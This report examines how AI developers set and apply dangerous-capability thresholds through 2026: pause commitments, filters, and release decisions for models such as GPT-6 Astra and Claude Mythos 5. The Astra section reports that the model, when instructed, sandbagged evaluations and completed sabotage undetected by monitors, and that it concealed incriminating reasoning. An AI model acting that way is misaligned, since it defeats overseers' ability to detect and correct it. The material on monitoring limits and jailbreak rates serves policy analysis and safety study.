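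OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it tightened security before finishing its assessment. Meta builds some of this caution into its definition of Critical, since a model can qualify if it poses a new kind of catastrophic risk that Meta cannot adequately estimate or limit.

The usual objection to "ruling out" a dangerous ability is that nobody can prove its absence. No practical number of failed attempts can exclude a very low success rate, so "rule out" can only mean that the company has a good argument that the ability is absent or too unreliable to matter.

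Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported did not settle how high the risk is. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but found that it had only a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act because it was uncertain about the risk.

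The default under uncertainty should therefore depend on what it triggers. Extra monitoring or restricted access for a few months is a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so a developer should need only reasonable doubt to impose it. A permanent halt to development is a much larger burden, and a company or legislature could fairly ask for stronger evidence first. Anthropic took precautions despite the ambiguous evidence in biology, which suggests that the difficulty is in persuading outsiders to share the burden.

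### Warning levels below the threshold

OpenAI's first framework had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. The company dropped Low and Medium in April 2025 because they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, concedes that every new model would be at least Medium and that OpenAI was willing to release Medium models. It still describes the change as a loss, because the lower levels gave people a scale for comparing models and judging how close each was to danger.

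In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked" levels to catch significant risks below its critical levels. It also sets "alert thresholds", meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. Anthropic says it may make sense to add an earlier, easier-to-measure threshold for AI research, with less demanding safeguards. OpenAI dropped the lower levels from its own policy, but thirteen months later its framework for regulators included a level below High, called Tier 1.

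A warning level needs enough margin below the danger threshold. Anthropic's original method included a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Under its 2024 rules, a fourfold increase called for a new round of tests. Under both rules, a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5, below the threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because nobody could say with confidence how large it should be, which was a fair criticism of the number six, but some margin is still needed.

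The case for warning levels below the threshold is strongest when they lead to action, such as starting a laboratory trial or building new filters. The company then gains months that it would not have had if it had started at the threshold. A level that triggers no action still gives commentators a useful scale, but it also adds paperwork for staff.

### Rewording a threshold as models approach it

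Anthropic, for example, has changed its wording often. In October 2024 it downgraded its threshold for models that can spread on their own to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, then put the standard into effect later that month. In April 2026 it changed how it judges whether a model meets the AI research threshold, in May it reworded the threshold for new weapons, and in July it revised the AI research threshold again.

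The July change concerns cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace because easy improvements were running out, but AI tools doubled it again, leaving the measured pace unchanged. Anthropic has decided that this would not cross the threshold, even though progress would be twice as fast as without the tools. It reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may continue without accelerating.

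That reading is coherent, but it makes the threshold harder to reach at a time when AI is doing more of the research. Sceptics will see a company changing the threshold as its models approach it. The counterargument is that early thresholds were guesses about systems nobody had built, and it would be foolish to keep a definition that no longer matches the danger. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2024, when it concluded that models able to spread themselves at the level it had first considered did not need ASL-3 protection. It has also added thresholds, including one in March 2025 for help to state weapons programmes.

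Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer changed a threshold to fix a real mistake or because the change was convenient. Anthropic's published list of changes, with its reasons, helps, but it would help more if developers also applied the old wording to their current models and published the result, so readers could see whether a change had exempted a model from stricter rules.

Leaving a threshold's wording unchanged can also cause problems. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the company said Astra might be at that level, still promised an update. OpenAI then rated Astra Critical under the 2025 wording. It had to work out what Critical safeguards should be when it already had a model that needed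 them, which an advance policy is supposed to prevent.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

Anthropic once committed publicly, as in the May 2025 version of its policy, not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop, regardless of what anyone else did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise. It gave three reasons: the evidence about whether models had crossed thresholds was too ambiguous to persuade others, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. As an example of the third, it cited RAND's judgement that security level 5 is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining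 the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

The argument behind these reasons is that frontier developers create the danger to society collectively. If a careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence policy. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

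The argument against pausing depends on how much a company's models add to the risk of catastrophe and how much its research and influence reduce it. Suppose the models add two percentage points, and pausing would end both effects. If the research and influence remove three points, pausing raises the total risk by one point. If they remove only one, pausing lowers it by one. Nobody has measured either effect, and a company has commercial reasons to think highly of its own influence. Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one, so the argument could lead all of them to continue.

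The collective-action argument is much stronger against a year-long pause than against one of a few weeks, because a company can evidently stop for a while on its own. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

Anthropic replaced the promise with a mix of plans and conditional commitments. It still says it will maintain its protections against weapons whatever its rivals do. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must get an outside review of the report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold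 and the public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic will still delay development or release in two situations, both involving a model past the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. The most likely situation is probably neither of these. If several companies are close together and one is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision to its leaders at the time.

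Outside opinion is divided. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It describes the roadmap and the risk reports as valuable but notes that both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. The main risk it identifies is that other companies will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

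*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account that does not speak for the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. People had nevertheless come to see the promise as binding. That defence is accurate, but it means the original promise was only a statement of intent, which the company could drop whenever keeping it became too burdensome.

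On balance, the withdrawal made Anthropic's policy more believable but less protective. Anthropic credits the old version with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous biology requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. A public goal may not motivate staff as strongly as a launch requirement did.

OpenAI had written a milder exception into its policy ten months earlier. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

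These conditions, especially the public announcement, are stricter than they might have been. But the last one compares OpenAI's safeguards with those of the developer that has the weakest. If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that condition with safeguards only slightly better than nothing. The requirement not to increase overall risk would then provide nearly all the protection, and it is easiest to meet when the rival has already raised that risk.

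Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but says such measures have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

### Proposals from late 2026

If companies cannot be careful alone, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds all of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a law in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

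A compulsory wait would address the complaint that stronger models appear before anyone has finished studying the current one. It would comfortably cover the 20 business days that outside evaluators want, but would be tight for an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. Compulsory testing does carry that danger, though less so if the law covers only the few companies at the frontier, which already spend enormous sums on training. The government's power to block training raises a harder problem, because officials would have to apply thresholds that the developers themselves find ambiguous.

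In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits together and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

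Such an agreement needs a measure that every company can use. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes a suggestion from Jakub Pachocki a week earlier: perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and over N tokens:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

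If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three correct tokens, its perplexity is (2 × 4 × 8)^(1/3), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

Perplexity has some of the advantages of a computing threshold. Developers can measure it throughout training with little computation, and it usually improves smoothly, so a company could predict when a model would reach a limit. It also reflects gains from better algorithms, which a count of operations does not. To compare companies fairly, someone would have to choose the test text, keep it out of the training data and adjust for the different ways models divide text into tokens.

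Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially awkward because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so developers could stay under the limit while building more dangerous systems.

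AISI's hacking tests support the first objection, because the same models could complete much longer tasks when they had more tokens, even though their weights, and therefore their perplexity on a fixed text, did not change. Someone would also have to decide what degree of advantage over people each perplexity corresponds to, since OpenAI wants to limit that advantage. Perplexity could still help identify models that need closer examination, but a limit based on it alone would leave out too much of what a finished system can do.

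## Decisions made at the thresholds in 2025 and 2026

From May 2025, developers had to apply these thresholds to models they had already built and wanted to sell. The evidence was rarely clear, so most of the early decisions were precautionary.

### The first precautions

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help beginners make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore switched on its ASL-3 protections, including filters that blocked a narrow set of requests about these weapons. It focused on biological weapons because of the harm they could cause. The protections left other uses of the model largely unaffected.

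Anthropic has since made this precaution its default. It now treats a strong new model as past the known weapons threshold unless it finds compelling evidence to the contrary, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to remove the filters.

In June 2025, as its models approached its High capability threshold in biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. It first rated a model High in biology later that year.

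After its models' scores on hacking puzzles rose sharply in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI warned publicly that upcoming models might reach High in cyber, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber, and it has strengthened its safeguards with each launch since.

OpenAI also began to give some customers more help than it gives the public. Only vetted security companies and researchers can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, for example, and Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that a June update made it more capable and more permissive. This is a sensible way to help defenders, but it makes vetting customers as important as the filters.

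### Mythos Preview and the missing threshold

Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely from 24 February 2026. It had not done this with any earlier model. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. In April Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Scoop: OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026), no AI company had restricted a new model in this way before.

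Anthropic states in a footnote to the model's system card that its policy did not require it to hold the model back. The policy has no cyber threshold, and the company judged that the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone. The best-known decision to hold back a model was therefore a judgement by the company's leaders, who deserve credit for it but could have decided the opposite without breaking any rule.

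Two months later Anthropic found a way to sell a slightly stronger model to the public. On 9 June it released the model in two forms with the same weights. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has new filters. These flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, building frontier AI, or copying the model's abilities into another model. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead. Software that connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal unless its developer has set up a fallback.

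As a result, Fable 5 is only about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. Anthropic made the filters broad so that it could launch sooner, and planned to make them more precise later. Until then, some people with harmless questions would get the weaker model. This is much less restrictive than keeping the whole model from the public, but it depends on the filters working. Anthropic describes its cyber safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

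### How Mythos 5 fell short of the new weapons threshold

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past its threshold for known weapons. It was harder to judge whether the model could help a well-funded team make new weapons, and Anthropic had reworded the threshold for that two weeks before the release.

The old wording covered a model that could "significantly help" such a team create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In April Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help, because they made scientists more productive in general. It said the threshold was meant for much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. Under version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace the scarce specialist.

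Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of this but was close, and called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence that the model might qualify was the exercise on rice disease, in which two teams of generalists beat all the specialists. Anthropic also cited a test in which models predicted which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. When researchers supplied data from a different variety of the virus, several older models did worse than they had with no data. Mythos 5 did about as well with the data as without it, which suggests better judgement about what evidence to trust.

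The case against was that Mythos 5 had weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. It tended to accept whatever plan a user proposed, and sometimes carried out a plan even after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic also could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

Mythos 5 would have been hard to place below the old threshold. According to its system card, the model can "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers when it has no safeguards, which is very close to the phrase Anthropic had just removed. But the new wording had less practical effect than this suggests, because Anthropic still added filters for advanced biology to Fable 5 and began offering Mythos 5's full biological abilities only to vetted users.

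Mowshowitz expects this pattern to continue. He thinks a company will change or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and will treat a plainly risky model as having crossed even if it is technically below the threshold. He considers the release decisions by Anthropic and OpenAI good so far, but wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. That seems right, because outsiders can't use a company's policy to predict what it will do if the company overrides its thresholds whenever its judgement differs from them.

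The filters also don't protect against some of the people this threshold covers, because a well-funded team might work for a state, and a state could try to steal the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It doesn't believe states are prioritising such attempts, and it was still developing stronger protection when it released the model. It rated the risk of catastrophe from new weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

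In September Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of the threshold. Outside reviewers who read the published evidence agreed, but thought too much of it came from a few people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some of the most important exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

The reviewers also doubted that one automated test on designing RNA sequences had shown the model's full ability. Scientists in the comparison group could spend two to three hours on the task, which would cost $300 to $750 at $150 to $250 an hour. The model had a million tokens, worth about $50. More tokens might have raised its score, as they do in hacking tests.

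Their most serious objection was that Anthropic had not reported any outside check of its conclusions on biology and chemistry, although it had given outside groups a similar version of the model to examine for other risks. Tests near this threshold will probably always depend on expert opinion, since nobody can safely build a new weapon to see whether a model helped. That is a good reason for outside experts to examine the unpublished evidence.

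### The government's withdrawal of two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order from the same month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice.

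The withdrawal went further than any restriction a developer had imposed under its own thresholds. Anthropic had applied its policy, judged the risks low and released the models, and the government overruled that decision within days. The withdrawal also affected the companies unequally, since OpenAI gave its vetted customers the stronger version of GPT-5.5-Cyber while Anthropic's models were unavailable.

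Governments have a good claim to make such decisions because they can bind every developer and know more about hostile states. But in November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Without those details, developers can't tell what evidence would lead to another withdrawal, and the public can't tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. People could check decisions against a published threshold, even a vague one.

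### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a threshold changing a company's plans, although the Hugging Face incident in July had already begun to change them. Astra was not involved in that incident. Immediately after it, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then restored each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.

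On 6 August, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day. Before it had a firm answer, it paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would stay slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's framework required.

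Because of these measures, a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, mainly because of its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first public warning.

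OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a model at the highest danger level if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The company had to deal with the danger that a criminal might use Astra to attack well-protected systems, and the danger that Astra might attack something without being asked.

Against criminals, OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. In tests Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, twelve attempts would have about a 66% chance of producing at least one:

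1 − 0.915^12 ≈ 0.66

OpenAI therefore adds separate filters, monitoring that follows a user across conversations, and stricter limits for accounts that look risky. These layers should make repeated attempts much harder than the calculation implies. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

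OpenAI relied mainly on better training to guard against unauthorised actions by the model. Astra respected explicit safety restrictions much more reliably than Sol. Other AI systems also check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned customers that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

The monitoring is probably the weakest part of this case. On the day of the release, OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI did not find that Astra did such things unprompted. But the monitors are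 there in case the training has failed, and a model that tried to cause harm would also try to hide it.

OpenAI's framework calls for the company to halt development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, and it announced the Critical finding together with its judgement that the safeguards were good enough. The formal finding therefore restricted very little, and outsiders had only two days to examine it before the release. OpenAI's earlier admission that it could not rule the ability out had most of the practical effect. If the company had waited for proof, it would have spent much of August developing a dangerous model under weaker security.

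### Eleven months without filters

While OpenAI was preparing Astra, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period to 15 July, that one of its own safeguards had failed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's biological filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. The failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters with Claude Opus 4, until April 2026.

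About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations. Outside companies had hired and vetted them, but many of these companies could not have screened out even people with the basic training described in the threshold for known weapons. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters' blocking and logging, so there is no record of what the filters would have caught.

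To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything that the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams.
- 378 came from red-teaming exercises.
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful involved knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

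That conclusion is plausible, since few people want to make such weapons and fewer still would take a contracting job to do it. But the search was weakest where an attacker had most reason to be. Anthropic says that someone dangerous could probably have been hired by one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer, and dangerous questions would have looked normal in that job. If the 30 conversations came from the 378, finding nothing concerning in them is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 35 concerning ones in the whole group. A company of Anthropic's size could easily have read the other 348.

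The same platforms had a second failure. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic was withholding that model from the public. It cut off the contractors' access on the day it found out. Nobody took the weights or accessed customer data.

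Anthropic has corrected its February report, which had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the risk from known weapons at the time of that report as low instead of very low. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The change is small, but it affects every decision that relied on the filters. Anthropic had justified releasing Opus 4 and its successors by arguing that strong filters made up for uncertain tests.

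Developers usually test such filters by paying people to find jailbreaks. This testing shows how well a filter works when it is on, so it would not have revealed that the filter was off for a whole group of users. Mowshowitz says that if someone told him they had got past Anthropic's filters, he would think there was a good chance they had gone around them altogether. Anthropic now believes it is more likely that other undiscovered gaps exist. It published the details partly so that other developers would look for the same problem. By mid-August no other developer had published anything comparable, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the report.

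The Risk Report also revealed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. In a test of diagnosing real problems from Anthropic's past work, Model 2 solved 62.8% and Mythos 5 solved 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%, so it judged that Model 2 had not reached the AI research threshold. Axios notes that Anthropic was less confident of this than in earlier reports because its clearest tests no longer register improvements.

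Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2, though not necessarily for safety reasons. Mowshowitz suggests that the model may be too dangerous to release or too useful to competitors, or that it may have been built for internal work. Withholding it protects the public from misuse by customers but doesn't reduce the risk from automated AI research, which happens inside the company.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and open weights

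Filters, vetting and monitoring can't protect an open-weight model, so its developer has to make the model itself safer before release.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported that month in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still gained 48 points, about five sixths of the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal.

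A likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming skill used to cause harm. A model that understands complicated software well enough to repair it can often work out how to break it, even if it has read little about attacks. Removing data may work better in subjects that depend more on specialised facts, such as parts of biology, but someone with the weights could train the model on the missing material.

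Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November. By 3 December the model led the open-weight models on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Moonshot's effort was worthwhile because it made the model a somewhat weaker hacking tool. But a model that scores 81% still has a great deal of ability, and nobody can recall it now that the weights are public.

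### How often a threshold changed a release

| Decision | Judgement | Effect on access | Part played by a written threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Known weapons not ruled out | Public release with weapons filters | Led to the filters |
| OpenAI's first High in biology, 2025 | High | Stronger safeguards | Led to the safeguards |
| OpenAI's first High in cyber, February 2026 | High | Release with cyber safeguards | Led to the safeguards |
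| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | New weapons threshold not crossed; no cyber threshold | Selected partners only | None |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Known weapons treated as crossed; new weapons not crossed | Fable 5 public with filters; Mythos 5 for vetted partners | Led to some of the filters |
| Commerce Department, June to July 2026 | Government decision under export controls | Two Anthropic models withdrawn for 19 days | No published threshold |
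| Anthropic's Model 2, August 2026 | AI research threshold not crossed | Internal use only | None announced |
| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Critical in cyber not ruled out, then confirmed | Delay, then public release with advanced hacking limited to testers | Led to part of the delay and to the limits |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October to November 2026 | Developer reduced hacking ability in training | Anyone can download it | None announced |

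In these nine cases, no written threshold permanently stopped a release. One delayed Astra's release, and the Hugging Face incident caused part of that delay. In five cases, including Astra's, a threshold led a company to add safeguards or limit what the public could do with a model. The three decisions that kept whole models from the public, even temporarily, were not based on a published threshold.

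The nine public cases are an incomplete record. They would miss a company that abandoned a risky model without telling anyone, or one that started building safeguards a year early because it expected to reach a threshold, and both would be successes for the policy. Thresholds also gave staff a reason to spend money and computing power on safety just before a launch, when the pressure to skip such work is greatest.

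Still, every restriction that a threshold triggered left the company able to sell its model to ordinary customers. The policies will face a harder test when a model crosses a threshold and its developer can't build safeguards it considers adequate. No developer has publicly reported that situation, so there is no evidence yet that any of these policies would keep a finished and profitable model off the market.
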